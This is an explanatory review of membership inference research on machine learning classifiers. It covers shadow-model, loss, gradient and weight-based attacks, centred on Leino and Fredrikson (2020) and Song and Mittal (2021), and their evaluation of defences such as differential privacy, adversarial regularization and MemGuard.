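# Membership inference at USENIX Security: Leino and Fredrikson (2020), Song and Mittal (2021) and what followed

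## Membership inference before 2020

A membership inference attack guesses whether a given record was in the data that trained a machine learning model. The attacker already has the record and learns only whether it was in the training set, but that fact can be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model on its patients' files, showing that a person's record was in the training set reveals that the person was a patient there. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a model built around one disease, where membership can reveal the diagnosis. The idea came from genetics, where Homer and colleagues showed in 2008 that statistics about a pooled DNA sample can reveal whether a known person contributed to it.

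Leino and Fredrikson (2019), in *Stolen Memories*, built an attack that compares the weights of the model under attack (the target model) with those of models trained on other data. They presented it at USENIX Security in 2020. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, presented at the same conference a year later, re-tested defences whose designers had reported attack accuracy close to random guessing. Leino and Fredrikson found leakage inside the model that earlier tests had missed, and Song and Mittal found missed leakage in the model's ordinary outputs. Both teams also objected to judging privacy by an average over all records, since an average that looks safe can hide a few people whom an attacker identifies with near certainty.

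### The guessing game

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) defined membership inference as a game in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, and Leino and Fredrikson use nearly the same definition.

1. The model's owner draws a training set from some population of labelled records and trains the target model on it.
2. A fair coin sets a hidden bit b. If b = 1, a referee picks a record at random from the training set, so the record is a member. If b = 0, the referee picks one from the population at large, a non-member.
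3. The attacker receives the record, its true label and access to the model. The attacker also knows what the population looks like and how large the training set is.
4. The attacker guesses b.

(Anyone checking the originals should know that Yeom and colleagues give members the value 0. Leino and Fredrikson's prose does the same, although their formulas for precision and recall only make sense with 1.)

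An attacker who sees only the record can't beat 50% accuracy, because any given record is equally likely to turn up whether it is drawn from a random training set or directly from the population. Any accuracy above 50% therefore measures what the model leaks. A record drawn from the population might also be in the training set, but in a large population this is too rare to matter.

An attacker may have black-box or white-box access to a model. With black-box access, the attacker can submit inputs and see outputs, typically a list of probabilities, one for each class. With white-box access, the attacker also has the weights and can recompute every intermediate step. Companies that sell predictions through an online interface offer black-box access. White-box access arises when somebody publishes a model for download or loses it in a security breach, and also in federated learning, where several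 parties train a shared model by exchanging parameter updates. Leino and Fredrikson add that white-box attacks are worth studying even when no outsider has the weights, because the model's owner can use the stronger attack to estimate the risk more cautiously.

### Scoring an attack

The correctness attack, which Leino and Fredrikson call the naive attack, labels a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. It needs only one query. They ran it against an image classifier trained on part of CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in 100 classes. The classifier was right on 97.7% of its training images and 31.2% of new ones, a difference of 66.5 percentage points, which is called the generalization gap. Given 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the attack would label 977 of the members and 312 of the non-members as members, and the usual measures can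 be calculated from those two counts.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (recall) | Share of members that the attacker identifies | 977 / 1,000 = 97.7% |
| False-positive rate | Share of non-members wrongly called members | 312 / 1,000 = 31.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | Share of correct guesses when members and non-members are equally common | (977 + 688) / 2,000 ≈ 83% |
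| Advantage | Twice the balanced accuracy minus one, which equals the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate | 0.665 |
| Precision | Share of records called members that are members | 977 / 1,289 ≈ 76% |

Leino and Fredrikson's measured values, 83.1% for accuracy and 75.7% for precision, are almost the same.

Although the attack is 83% accurate, about one in four of the records it labels as members are not members, and it gives the attacker no way to tell which. The model's owner also wants it to classify new records correctly, so a correct classification is weak evidence that any one person's record was in the training data. Precision also depends on how common members are. With nine non-members for every member, the same attack on the same model would have a precision of about 26%, even though its false positive and false negative rates would not change. An attacker can get perfect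 recall without learning anything, by labeling every record a member. Leino and Fredrikson argue that confidently identifying even one training record is already a privacy violation, so they care more about precision than recall.

### Shadow models

The correctness attack discards most of the model's output. A classifier that gives the right class a probability of 0.99 on one record and 0.40 on another may be correct both times, but the difference could be a clue to membership. Shokri and colleagues set out to learn such clues from examples. Because the attacker doesn't know which records are in the target's training set, the target itself provides no labeled examples. They therefore built imitations of the target, called shadow models, whose training records the attacker does know.

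1. The attacker gathers data resembling the target's training data and trains several shadow models on parts of it, using the same learning algorithm or the same commercial service as the target's owner.
2. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of records it has never processed, and labels the resulting outputs "in" or "out".
3. On these labelled outputs the attacker trains a second set of classifiers, one for each class of the original task, to tell "in" from "out". To attack a record, the attacker queries the target and passes the output to the classifier for that record's true class.

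Shokri and colleagues used between 10 and 100 shadow models, depending on the dataset. They attacked models that Google's and Amazon's cloud services had trained on 10,000 shopping histories, without knowing what kind of model either service had built. Median precision across the 100 classes was 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's in its default configuration, with recall close to 100% for both. On Texas hospital-stay records, where the task was to predict a patient's main procedure, precision exceeded 70% for half of the classes.

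An attacker who has no data similar to the target's training data can generate some by altering a random record until the target classifies it with high confidence. The resulting records are then used to train the shadow models. With synthetic shopping records, the attack still reached a precision of 90% against Google's model, though recall fell to 53%. *ML-Leaks* (2018), by Salem and colleagues, further reduced the attack's requirements by using a single shadow model.

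Hiding the probabilities gave only partial protection. When Shokri and colleagues made their own hospital model return only the predicted class, attack accuracy fell from 83% to 73%. Regularization, which penalizes large weights to discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely, was more effective. On the shopping data, a moderate penalty raised the model's test accuracy from 66% to 72% and cut attack accuracy from 92% to 77%. A penalty ten times stronger cut attack accuracy to 53% but lowered the model's test accuracy to 63%.

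### What overfitting explains

The success of regularization suggests that membership inference exploits overfitting, a model's tendency to do better on its training data than on new data. The correctness attack's true-positive rate is the model's training accuracy and its false-positive rate is the test accuracy, so its advantage is exactly the generalization gap. Yeom and colleagues proved a general version for any measure of error (a loss) that cannot exceed some maximum B. If the attacker answers "non-member" with probability equal to the loss on the record divided by B, the advantage equals the average generalization error divided by B. A classifier with a large generalization gap therefore leaks membership information.

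They also tried an attack that calls a record a member if the model's loss on it is lower than the average training loss. The attack needs only one query and the average training loss, which developers often publish. They tested it against networks of the size that Shokri and colleagues had attacked. On CIFAR-100 its precision was 87%, while the shadow-model attack had exceeded 99%. On the ten-class version, CIFAR-10, its precision was 69%, compared with 72 to 74% for the shadow models. Recall was above 99% for both attacks. The loss of precision is modest for an attack that needs no shadow training, and the result should have made researchers wary of assuming that a learned attack is always the right benchmark.

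Yeom and colleagues showed that a model with no generalization gap can still leak almost everything about membership if its trainer colludes with the attacker. The two share secret keys. For each training record, the trainer adds scrambled copies with scrambled labels, both computed from the keys. To test a record, the attacker scrambles it the same way, queries the model on the results, and answers "member" if the model's predictions match the scrambled labels. On ordinary inputs, the model behaves almost as it would have without the tampering.

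This settles the logical point, but it requires a malicious trainer, so it is weak evidence about models trained in good faith. The cloud experiments are more relevant to those. Google's shopping model had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy than one of Amazon's (34 points against 50), yet the shadow-model attack was more precise against Google's, with a median precision of 94% against 84%. Shokri and colleagues concluded that a model's structure and type matter as well as its overfitting.

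### Using the gradients

If two models with similar gaps can leak different amounts, some of the evidence may lie inside them. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, extended the black-box attack to the outputs of the hidden layers and gained almost nothing. The early layers respond to generic features that members and non-members share, and most of what the late layers reveal is also in the final output.

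They turned instead to the gradient, a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction and amount by which each weight should change to reduce the loss on a record. Training repeatedly makes these changes for the training records, and only for them, which pushes their gradients towards zero. A network may have millions of weights, far more than it has training examples, so the gradients of members and non-members can differ even when the predictions look alike. The attacker computes the gradient for the record being tested, layer by layer, and feeds it, along with the loss, the label and the layer outputs, to a neural network that returns a probability of membership.

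On a publicly available CIFAR-100 DenseNet with 82% test accuracy, the attack was right 74.3% of the time. It is harder to tell how much of this came from white-box access, because Nasr and colleagues give black-box accuracy on the model as 54.5% in their introduction and 67.7% in their detailed results. The lower figure would be a poor benchmark anyway, because training accuracy was 100% and the correctness attack alone should reach about 59%. A comparison with a smaller network, a ResNet, is more informative. The gap between training and test accuracy was similar for the two models, at 18 points for the DenseNet and 16 for the ResNet, but the attack reached only 64.3% on the ResNet, which has 1.7 million weights to the DenseNet's 25.6 million.

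This form of the attack generously assumes that the attacker already knows many of the training records. To train their attack network, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker half of the target's training set, marked as members (25,000 of 50,000 images in the CIFAR-100 experiments). They also built a version that needs no known members. It sorts records into two clusters and labels the one with smaller gradients as members, and it reached 71.2% on DenseNet. Leino and Fredrikson contrasted their attack with the main version because they wanted a white-box attack for someone who knows none of the training records.

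### Differential privacy as a limit on attacks

All of these results describe particular attacks, and a better one may always come along. Differential privacy is a guarantee against every attack at once. It limits how much any single record can change the outcome of training, usually because the trainer caps each record's influence on an update and then adds random noise. Formally, a training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outcomes,

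Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε is stricter, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Yeom and colleagues proved that with δ = 0, no attacker's advantage can exceed e^ε − 1. Removing a record from the training set can reduce the probability that the attacker says "member" by a factor of at most e^ε, so the true-positive rate is at most e^ε times the false-positive rate. The advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so it is at most (e^ε − 1) times the false-positive rate, which cannot exceed 1.

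At ε = 0.25 this caps the advantage at 0.284 and balanced accuracy at 64.2%. Once ε reaches ln 2, about 0.69, the cap is 1 or more and no longer limits the advantage, partly because the formula is loose. Applying the definition to the answer "non-member" as well gives a tighter limit, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is one third at ε = ln 2. But at ε = 10 even this limit exceeds 0.9999, and developers of complex models have often chosen values that large or larger to keep their models accurate.

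Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, measured how much protection differentially private models provide in practice. They trained logistic regressions and small neural networks on CIFAR-100 and on shopping records, with ε ranging from 0.01 to 1,000, and attacked them with the shadow-model method and the loss comparison of Yeom and colleagues. As ε increased, the theoretical cap on leakage became meaningless well before either attack detected any leakage or the models became useful.

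The neural network on CIFAR-100 is the most extreme case. The simplest accounting method adds up the ε of each training step. Under this method, the network's accuracy at ε = 100 was about 91% lower than that of its unprotected counterpart. Tighter accounting methods require less noise for the same ε, and they reduced the accuracy loss to about 24%. But less noise also gives less actual protection, and at ε = 1,000 the loss comparison attack achieved an advantage of 0.399 against a network trained under the tightest method. Jayaraman and Evans found no setting for this network that combined acceptable accuracy with strong privacy.

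The noise still made the attack less effective at values of ε where the guarantee is worthless. Against the unprotected network, the attacker correctly identified 7,716 of 10,000 members with 94% precision. Across five separate private training runs at ε = 1,000, the attacker could consistently identify 2,386 members, with 82% precision. These figures don't establish a safety margin, because an attack gives only a lower limit on leakage. Jayaraman and Evans said that stronger attacks than theirs might exist, and that some of the gap they had measured might be due to the attacks available at the time.

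## Leino and Fredrikson's attack on model weights (2020)

The features a model uses to classify a record can reveal that the record was in its training set, even if the model classifies new records just as well. Leino and Fredrikson illustrate this with a network trained to recognize people in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of face photographs. One training photograph of Tony Blair has a distinctive pink background. They mapped which parts of an image contributed most to the answer "Tony Blair". The face contributed most in three photographs from outside the training set, but the pink background contributed most in the training photograph. Pink backgrounds are not generally associated with Blair, so a model that uses one to identify him probably learned to do so from a photograph like this one.

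In their second example, which is hypothetical, every celebrity wears sunglasses in 10% of photographs, but one celebrity wears them in 30% of that person's training photographs. The model may learn to treat sunglasses as evidence for that person, and a picture of that person in sunglasses is then somewhat more likely to have been in the training set. This is weak evidence of membership, but an attacker can add it to evidence from many other features. A model trained on a more typical sample could give the same probabilities for different reasons, and an attacker who sees only outputs couldn't tell the two models apart.

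### The best test in an idealized case

To turn this into a test, Leino and Fredrikson start with simplified data. Within each class, the features are independent and each follows a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Feature j has population mean μ*ⱼ and variance σⱼ². A training set is a finite sample, so its mean, μ̂ⱼ, differs from μ*ⱼ by chance. They treat members as draws from a Gaussian centred on μ̂ⱼ and non-members as draws from one centred on μ*ⱼ, with the same variance. They first assume that the attacker knows these means and variances.

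Members and non-members are equally common in the guessing game, so by Bayes' rule the probability of membership depends only on how likely the record is under each curve:

Pr[member | x] = s(log [p̂(x) / p*(x)]), where s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t).

The logistic function s converts log-odds into a probability. Because the features are independent, the logarithm is a sum with one term for each feature, (xⱼ − μ*ⱼ)²/(2σⱼ²) − (xⱼ − μ̂ⱼ)²/(2σⱼ²). The squares of xⱼ cancel, which leaves a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

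Pr[member | x] = s(Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ + b), with wⱼ = (μ̂ⱼ − μ*ⱼ)/σⱼ² and b = Σⱼ (μ*ⱼ² − μ̂ⱼ²)/(2σⱼ²).

Under these assumptions, no other test is more accurate. A feature gets a large weight only if its training mean is far from its population mean relative to its variance. Each class has its own weights, and the attacker can choose the right ones because they know the record's true label.

For a single feature with μ* = 0, μ̂ = 0.2 and σ = 1, the weight is 0.2 and the constant is −0.02. A record with x = 2 therefore has log-odds of 0.2 × 2 − 0.02 = 0.38, which gives a probability of membership of about 0.59, only slightly better than chance. Ten independent features that each contributed 0.38 would give log-odds of 3.8 and a probability of about 0.98.

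### Proxy models in place of the unknown means

A real attacker knows neither mean, but a linear classifier's weights contain information about them. On the same idealized data, the best linear classifier gives feature j a weight of μ̂ⱼ/σⱼ² for a given class. The attacker therefore trains a proxy model on other data from the same source, using the same algorithm and settings. The proxy's weight is μ̃ⱼ/σⱼ², where μ̃ⱼ is the mean in the proxy's own training data and should be close to μ*ⱼ. Subtracting the proxy's weight from the target's gives (μ̂ⱼ − μ̃ⱼ)/σⱼ², which is approximately the weight in the theorem. The attacker subtracts the constants in the same way. Leino and Fredrikson call this attack bayes-wb ("wb" for white-box). Because μ̃ⱼ also deviates from μ*ⱼ by chance, they averaged ten proxies in their experiments.

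Leino and Fredrikson first tested bayes-wb on artificial data that satisfied its assumptions, with 75 features and ten classes. The target classified every record correctly, whether or not it was in the training set, so the correctness attack could do no better than guess. With 100 training records, bayes-wb was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 61.8% for an attacker who knew the true means. With 400 training records, the figures fell to 55.0% and 56.8%, since the mean of a larger sample is closer to the population's. Yeom and colleagues had needed a malicious trainer to get leakage from a model with no generalization gap. Leino and Fredrikson trained their model honestly, although on data that satisfied the attack's assumptions.

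If real data don't fit the bell curves, subtraction may be the wrong way to compare weights. The second attack, general-wb, therefore trains a small neural network to make the comparison. This network takes one weight from the target and the matching weight from the proxy, and returns a weight for the attack. To train it, the attacker splits the available data in two, trains a shadow model on one part and a proxy on the other, and adjusts the comparison network until the resulting attack separates the shadow model's training records from the rest. The attacker repeats this over many splits to get more examples. On the artificial data, the smallest adequate comparison network learned to subtract almost exactly.

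### Extending the attack to deep networks

Both attacks compare weights one by one. This works for a linear classifier because its inputs mean the same thing in every model. The weight for a patient's age, for example, is in the same place in the target and the proxy. In a deep network, training creates the internal features, starting from random weights, so a feature at position 17 of a layer in one network may be at position 203 in another, or may not exist there.

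*Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting* (Cretu, de Montjoye and colleagues, 2023) later measured how much this matters, using a network close to Leino and Fredrikson's on CIFAR-10. Cretu and colleagues trained attacks to recognize members from the values in the second-to-last layer, and scored them by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. An attack trained on the target itself, with known members, reached 0.805, while one trained on shadow models reached only 0.509. Giving the shadow models the target's starting weights raised the second score to 0.750, and Cretu and colleagues identified different starting weights as the main cause of the mismatch.

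Leino and Fredrikson avoid the problem by training the proxy on the target's own internal features.

1. The attacker cuts the target at some layer. The lower part, h, turns a record x into internal features z = h(x), and the upper part, g, turns those features into a score for each class.
2. The attacker runs other data from the same source through h, without changing h, and trains a new upper part on the results. The old and new upper parts now take the same features in the same order.
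3. At the record under test, the attacker approximates each upper part by a linear function.
4. The attacker compares the two linear functions by subtraction or with the learned comparison, as before, and obtains a membership score.
5. After repeating this for every layer, the attacker combines the scores with another small network, trained on shadow models.

The third step uses an influence measure, a number for how much a feature contributes to an output. The influence of feature j is the average slope of the class score with respect to that feature, along the straight line from zero to z:

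χⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂g/∂zⱼ)(tz) dt.

These influences satisfy g(z) = Σⱼ χⱼzⱼ + g(0), so at this record they act as the weights of a linear model with constant g(0). The influences differ from record to record unless the cut is just below the final layer, where g is already linear and the influences are its ordinary weights.

On all four image datasets tested, the combined attack was substantially more accurate than an attack on any single layer, which shows that the layers leak partly different information. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the combined attack's advantage exceeded the sum of the single-layer attacks' advantages.

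The method takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to train proxies for every layer of every shadow model, so Cretu and colleagues re-tested bayes-wb on the final layer only. On CIFAR-10 it had an AUC of 0.708, compared with 0.726 for a plain shadow-model attack on the same internal values. After they reordered the shadow models' neurons to match the target's, the plain attack reached 0.805. The full version of bayes-wb might have done better, since combining layers had helped so much in the original experiments. But Cretu and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the result was weak because a proxy with only its last layer trained on its data doesn't memorize that data the way the target memorized its own.

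### Choosing a threshold

Leino and Fredrikson consider it arguably worse for an attacker to identify one member confidently than to identify every member with very little confidence. Their attack therefore needs a score that reliably separates strong guesses from weak ones. On the idealized data, the score is the exact probability of membership, so the attacker could act only on scores above a threshold such as 0.9. On real data, the score may differ from that probability, and the attacker has no known members to check it against.

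The attacker knows that the data used to build the attack is outside the training set. Leino and Fredrikson score a sample of these records, separately for each class, and set the threshold at a chosen percentile, α. With α = 0.99, only 1% of these known non-members score above the threshold. Choosing α thus sets an approximate false-positive rate of 1 − α, a measure that later became the standard basis for comparing attacks. The true rate may be somewhat higher because the proxies were fitted to these same records, so the records tend to score lower than fresh non-members.

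Precision also depends on how many members score above the threshold, which the attacker can't observe. In the experiments, raising α to 0.90 or 0.99 increased the precision of both new attacks, often by ten percentage points or more. Doing the same sometimes lowered the precision of the shadow-model attack, because its high scores were poor evidence of membership.

### Results on nine datasets

Leino and Fredrikson tested the attacks on nine real datasets: three medical, two financial or census (German Credit and Adult), and four of images. They trained each target on a quarter of the records, used another quarter as non-members and gave the remaining half to the attacker. They repeated this over ten random splits and averaged the results. The networks were small even for 2020, with one hidden layer for tabular data and two convolutional layers plus a 500-neuron layer for images. The shadow-model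 attack followed Shokri and colleagues and used ten shadow models.

Balanced accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

| Dataset | Generalization gap (points) | Correctness attack | Shadow-model attack | bayes-wb | general-wb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin | 4.3 | 52.2 | 50.0 | 51.4 | 52.3 |
| Pima Diabetes | 3.3 | 51.7 | 50.8 | 51.7 | 51.9 |
| Hepatitis | 18.7 | 59.5 | 55.3 | 60.5 | 61.8 |
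| German Credit | 23.6 | 61.8 | 58.2 | 62.3 | 62.2 |
| Adult | 1.2 | 50.6 | 52.4 | 50.7 | 51.6 |
| MNIST | 1.1 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 57.5 | 52.1 |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 16.4 | 58.2 | 59.7 | 61.8 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 33.2 | 66.6 | 68.4 | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.5 | 83.1 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 87.2 |

One of the new attacks was the most accurate on every dataset except Adult, but mostly by a small margin. Except on MNIST, the gain over the better of the two older attacks was at most 2.5 points. Hepatitis has only 155 records, so its gain of 2.3 points amounts to about two records per split.

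The shadow-model attack was less accurate than the correctness attack on four of the nine datasets, even though it used much more information. Leino and Fredrikson suspect that it had overfitted to quirks of the shadow models. On the face photographs, the correctness attack also made 88% of the shadow-model attack's correct guesses.

On Adult, the shadow-model attack was 52.4% accurate, compared with 51.6% for general-wb. It identified every member, but its accuracy implies that it also labelled about 95% of non-members as members. Its precision was 51.4%, between general-wb's 51.6% and bayes-wb's 51.2%, which contradicts Leino and Fredrikson's claim that both of their attacks were more precise than the older ones in all cases. None of these attacks would reveal much about a particular person in that dataset.

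The MNIST results best support their main idea. The target was 99.8% accurate on its training images and 98.7% on new ones, and both older attacks performed close to guessing. The advantage of bayes-wb was 12.5 times that of the correctness attack. With a higher threshold, general-wb reached about 75% precision, so the small generalization gap did not protect every training record.

At 75% precision, one in four flagged records is a non-member, so "confidently" is too strong a word. Leino and Fredrikson also don't report what share of members the attack found at that threshold. Each split had 17,500 members and 17,500 non-members. If the false-positive rate was 1%, the attack flagged about 175 non-members and 525 members, or 3% of all members.

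The averages for general-wb on MNIST before calibration are also hard to reconcile. A precision of 64.0% and a recall of 42.1% would normally imply an accuracy of about 59%, well above the reported 52.1%. This can happen if the attack's results varied widely between splits, in which case its average precision is a poor predictor of its precision in any single attempt.

### Dropout and differential privacy

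Some defences alter only the model's output, for example by rounding its probabilities or returning only the top few. These don't protect against someone who has the weights and can recompute the original output. Leino and Fredrikson therefore tested two defences that change training.

Dropout, a form of regularization that switches off random parts of the network during training, made little difference to the attack's accuracy in most cases. But it usually improved the model, raising test accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 25.7% to 31.2%, so Leino and Fredrikson consider it a modest defence with no downside. The image models in the table above already used it.

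To test differential privacy as a defense, Leino and Fredrikson trained models with ε set to 0.25, 1, 4 and 16, and attacked them with general-wb. The attack weakened quickly as ε fell. At ε = 0.25, its highest accuracy was 53.5%, on the face photographs, compared with a theoretical cap of 64.2% for that ε. At ε = 16, a value that other researchers had found in some of Apple's software, protection was unreliable. On the breast cancer, diabetes and face data, differential privacy at this setting protected members less than dropout did, and it also made the models less accurate.

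The test accuracy of the private models, in percent, puts these results in perspective.

| Dataset | No defence | ε = 0.25 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin | 94.4 | 60.9 | 80.8 |
| Pima Diabetes | 75.6 | 67.3 | 65.4 |
| Hepatitis | 81.0 | 55.5 | 81.7 |
| German Credit | 70.1 | 61.0 | 69.8 |
| Adult | 84.9 | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| MNIST | 97.3 | 10.6 | 33.1 |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 84.2 | 11.6 | 46.3 |
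| CIFAR-10 | 62.1 | 10.1 | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The private CIFAR models were no more accurate than chance, which is 10% for ten classes and 1% for a hundred. A model that has learned nothing from its training data has almost nothing to leak, so the attack's failure against these models is weak evidence about private models accurate enough to be useful. The same goes for Adult. German Credit was the only dataset on which Leino and Fredrikson found that ε = 16 gave good protection with almost no loss of accuracy. The Hepatitis model also stayed accurate, but general-wb did at least as well against it as the shadow-model attack had done against the unprotected model.

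Some of the damage may come from how Leino and Fredrikson tuned the training. They varied only the amount of noise and chose the other settings by rules of thumb, and they acknowledge that different settings could give a better trade-off. They also suggest training most of the network on public data and only the top layers on private data, with differential privacy. This would give their attack fewer layers to work with, but they did not test it.

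### Limits of the evidence

The attacker in these experiments can build the attack with half of each dataset, which comes from the same source as the training data, and knows the target's training algorithm and settings. If the attacker's data came from a different hospital than the training data, for example, the attacker might mistake differences between the hospitals for signs of membership. Attacks still commonly assume data from the same source. *LeakBoost* (2026), a white-box attack, also gives the attacker other data from the same distribution.

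The 75% precision on MNIST also depends on half the records being members. With nine non-members for every member, it would fall to 25%.

Results for small networks also do not carry over directly to large ones. The theory implies that leakage shrinks as the training set grows, because the training set's means approach the population's. On Adult, the attacks became weaker as Leino and Fredrikson increased the data from 6,105 records to 48,841, and at full size the advantage was below 4%. But the two CIFAR datasets are larger than Adult and leaked far more, so the number of records alone does not determine the risk. Larger networks can memorize more, and these experiments do not isolate that effect.

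The comparison also covers only two black-box attacks, so it can't show that the weights were necessary. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) had derived that, under some assumptions about how a model's weights are distributed, the best possible attack needs only the loss, which an attacker can calculate from the model's output.

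## Song and Mittal's re-test of attacks and defences (2021)

Leino and Fredrikson had found that a trained shadow-model attack sometimes did worse than checking whether the model's prediction was correct. Song and Mittal found the same weakness in the tests of two well-regarded defences, which had relied mainly on neural networks trained to recognize members. A network with the wrong number of layers or the wrong learning rate can miss leakage. Song and Mittal proposed simple attacks with almost nothing to tune. Because earlier evaluations reported only averages over all records, they also proposed a score that estimates the risk to each record.

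### Attacks that need only a threshold

Each of these attacks reduces the model's output to a single measure. The correctness attack is the simplest. The confidence attack classifies a record as a member if the model gives the record's true class a probability above some threshold. This is close to Yeom and colleagues' loss comparison, because the usual loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. The entropy attack measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over the classes. Training makes the model more certain about its training records, so low entropy suggests membership.

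Earlier confidence attacks used one threshold for every class. Song and Mittal set a separate threshold for each class, because a model may be more confident about new records in one class than in another. The attacker trains a shadow model and picks the threshold for each class that best separates the shadow model's training records from other records. On Texas100, the hospital-stay data that Shokri and colleagues had used, this raised the accuracy of the confidence attack from 64.7% to 67.8%. According to Song and Mittal, Google's TensorFlow Privacy library has since incorporated their tests.

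Ordinary entropy ignores the true label. A model that is certain and wrong has the same entropy as one that is certain and right, although only the second suggests membership. Song and Mittal therefore defined a modified prediction entropy. If the model gives class i the probability pᵢ and the true class is y, it is

−(1 − p_y) log p_y − Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ log(1 − pᵢ).

Modified entropy falls as the probability of the true class rises, and rises with the probability of any wrong class. It is zero when the model assigns probability 1 to the true class and infinite when it assigns probability 1 to a wrong class.

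Suppose a model gives three classes the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The ordinary entropy is 0.80 whichever class is right. If the first class is right, the modified entropy is 0.3 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 0.223 + 0.1 × 0.105, or about 0.16. If the third class is right, it is 0.9 × 2.303 + 0.7 × 1.204 + 0.2 × 0.223, or about 2.96.

Modified entropy beat ordinary entropy on every model Song and Mittal tested, by between 0.3 and 19.4 percentage points. It beat plain confidence by at most 1.8 points, and on several models not at all. The gain over ordinary entropy comes from using the true label, which the confidence attack already does.

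### Two defences that seemed to work

In *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) built an attack into training. They trained a classifier and an attack network in alternating steps.

1. The attack network receives the classifier's output on a record, together with the true label, and learns to tell training records from a separate reference set.
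2. The classifier adjusts its weights to reduce both its own errors and the attack network's success.

In symbols, the classifier f and the attack network h solve

min_f [ L(f) + λ · max_h G(f, h) ],

where L is the classifier's loss, G is the attack network's gain and λ sets how much privacy counts against accuracy. Nasr and colleagues argued that when this game reaches its equilibrium no attacker can do better than guess, and they described the method as guaranteeing membership privacy. The argument assumes sufficiently flexible networks and training that actually reaches the equilibrium.

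MemGuard (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) alters a model's outputs and leaves the trained model unchanged. The defender first trains their own attack classifier, then looks for the smallest change to each query's output probabilities that brings this classifier's score to 0.5, so that it can't tell members from non-members. Pushing it to the wrong answer would be worse, because an attacker who knew about the defence could reverse every guess. The altered probabilities must still add up to one, and the most likely class must stay the same, so the model loses no accuracy.

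The defender also sets a budget for the average size of the changes. When queries need changes larger than the budget, the defender applies the changes to only some of them. The same query always gets the same answer, so an attacker can't recover the original probabilities by repeating it.

### What the re-tests found

Both teams had reported attack accuracies close to 50%. Song and Mittal trained models using each team's procedure and ran their own attacks on them. The training procedures differ, so the two Texas100 models below are not the same. All figures are balanced accuracy in percent, except those reported by the adversarial regularization team, which measured accuracy differently.

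| Defence | Dataset | Best simple attack, no defence | Designers' figure, with defence | Correctness attack, with defence | Best simple attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularization | Purchase100 (shopping) | 67.1 | 51.6 | 58.1 | 59.5 |
| Adversarial regularization | Texas100 | 67.8 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 58.6 |
| MemGuard | Location30 (check-ins) | 78.1 | 50.1 | 68.7 | 69.1 |
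| MemGuard | Texas100 | 79.4 | 50.3 | 74.2 | 74.2 |

Both defences reduced leakage by between 5 and 9 points, but neither came close to eliminating it. In every row, the correctness attack alone accounts for more than half of the difference between the designers' figure and the new one. Finding that part required no new attack, because it follows from the model's accuracy. Nasr and colleagues reported that their defended Purchase100 model correctly classified 92.2% of its training records and 76.5% of new ones, which puts the correctness attack's accuracy at about 58%. One of their undefended image classifiers had a training accuracy of 99% and a test accuracy of 44.7%. The correctness attack should reach 77% accuracy against it, yet they reported 53.2% for their attack network.

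Some of this discrepancy may come from how they measured accuracy. They averaged the probability that the attack network gave to the right answer, whereas Song and Mittal counted correct guesses. A network that gave every member a probability of 0.52 and every non-member 0.48 would classify them all correctly but score only 52% by their measure. The 51.6% and 59.5% figures are therefore not directly comparable. But the defended model still had a generalization gap of 16 points, and a model with a gap that large cannot be safe from the correctness attack.

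Nasr and colleagues had compared their defence with a penalty on large weights. A penalty strong enough to bring the attack's accuracy close to random guessing cut test accuracy on Purchase100 to 32.1%, less than half of what their own method achieved. Song and Mittal chose early stopping, an alternative that takes less computation because it ends ordinary training after fewer passes over the data.

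| Dataset | Method | Test accuracy (%) | Best simple attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | Adversarial regularization | 76.6 | 59.5 |
| Purchase100 | Early stopping | 76.4 | 59.2 |
| Texas100 | Adversarial regularization | 46.4 | 58.6 |
| Texas100 | Early stopping | 47.9 | 59.5 |

On Texas100 the early-stopped model leaked slightly more but was also more accurate, so neither method is clearly better. Unlike early stopping, adversarial regularization needs a second network and a reference set, which for Purchase100 was as large as the training set. Song and Mittal recommend comparing any proposed defence that reduces accuracy with an early-stopped model of similar accuracy. This seems clearly right, since otherwise readers could credit the defence with a benefit that less training would also have produced.

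MemGuard does not reduce accuracy, so early stopping is not a useful comparison for it. MemGuard fails because it never changes the predicted class and so cannot affect the correctness attack, which reached 74.2% on Texas100 with or without the defence. That is about as good as the best of the six attacks that Jia and colleagues had tried on their undefended Texas100 model and designed MemGuard to stop, which reached 74.0%.

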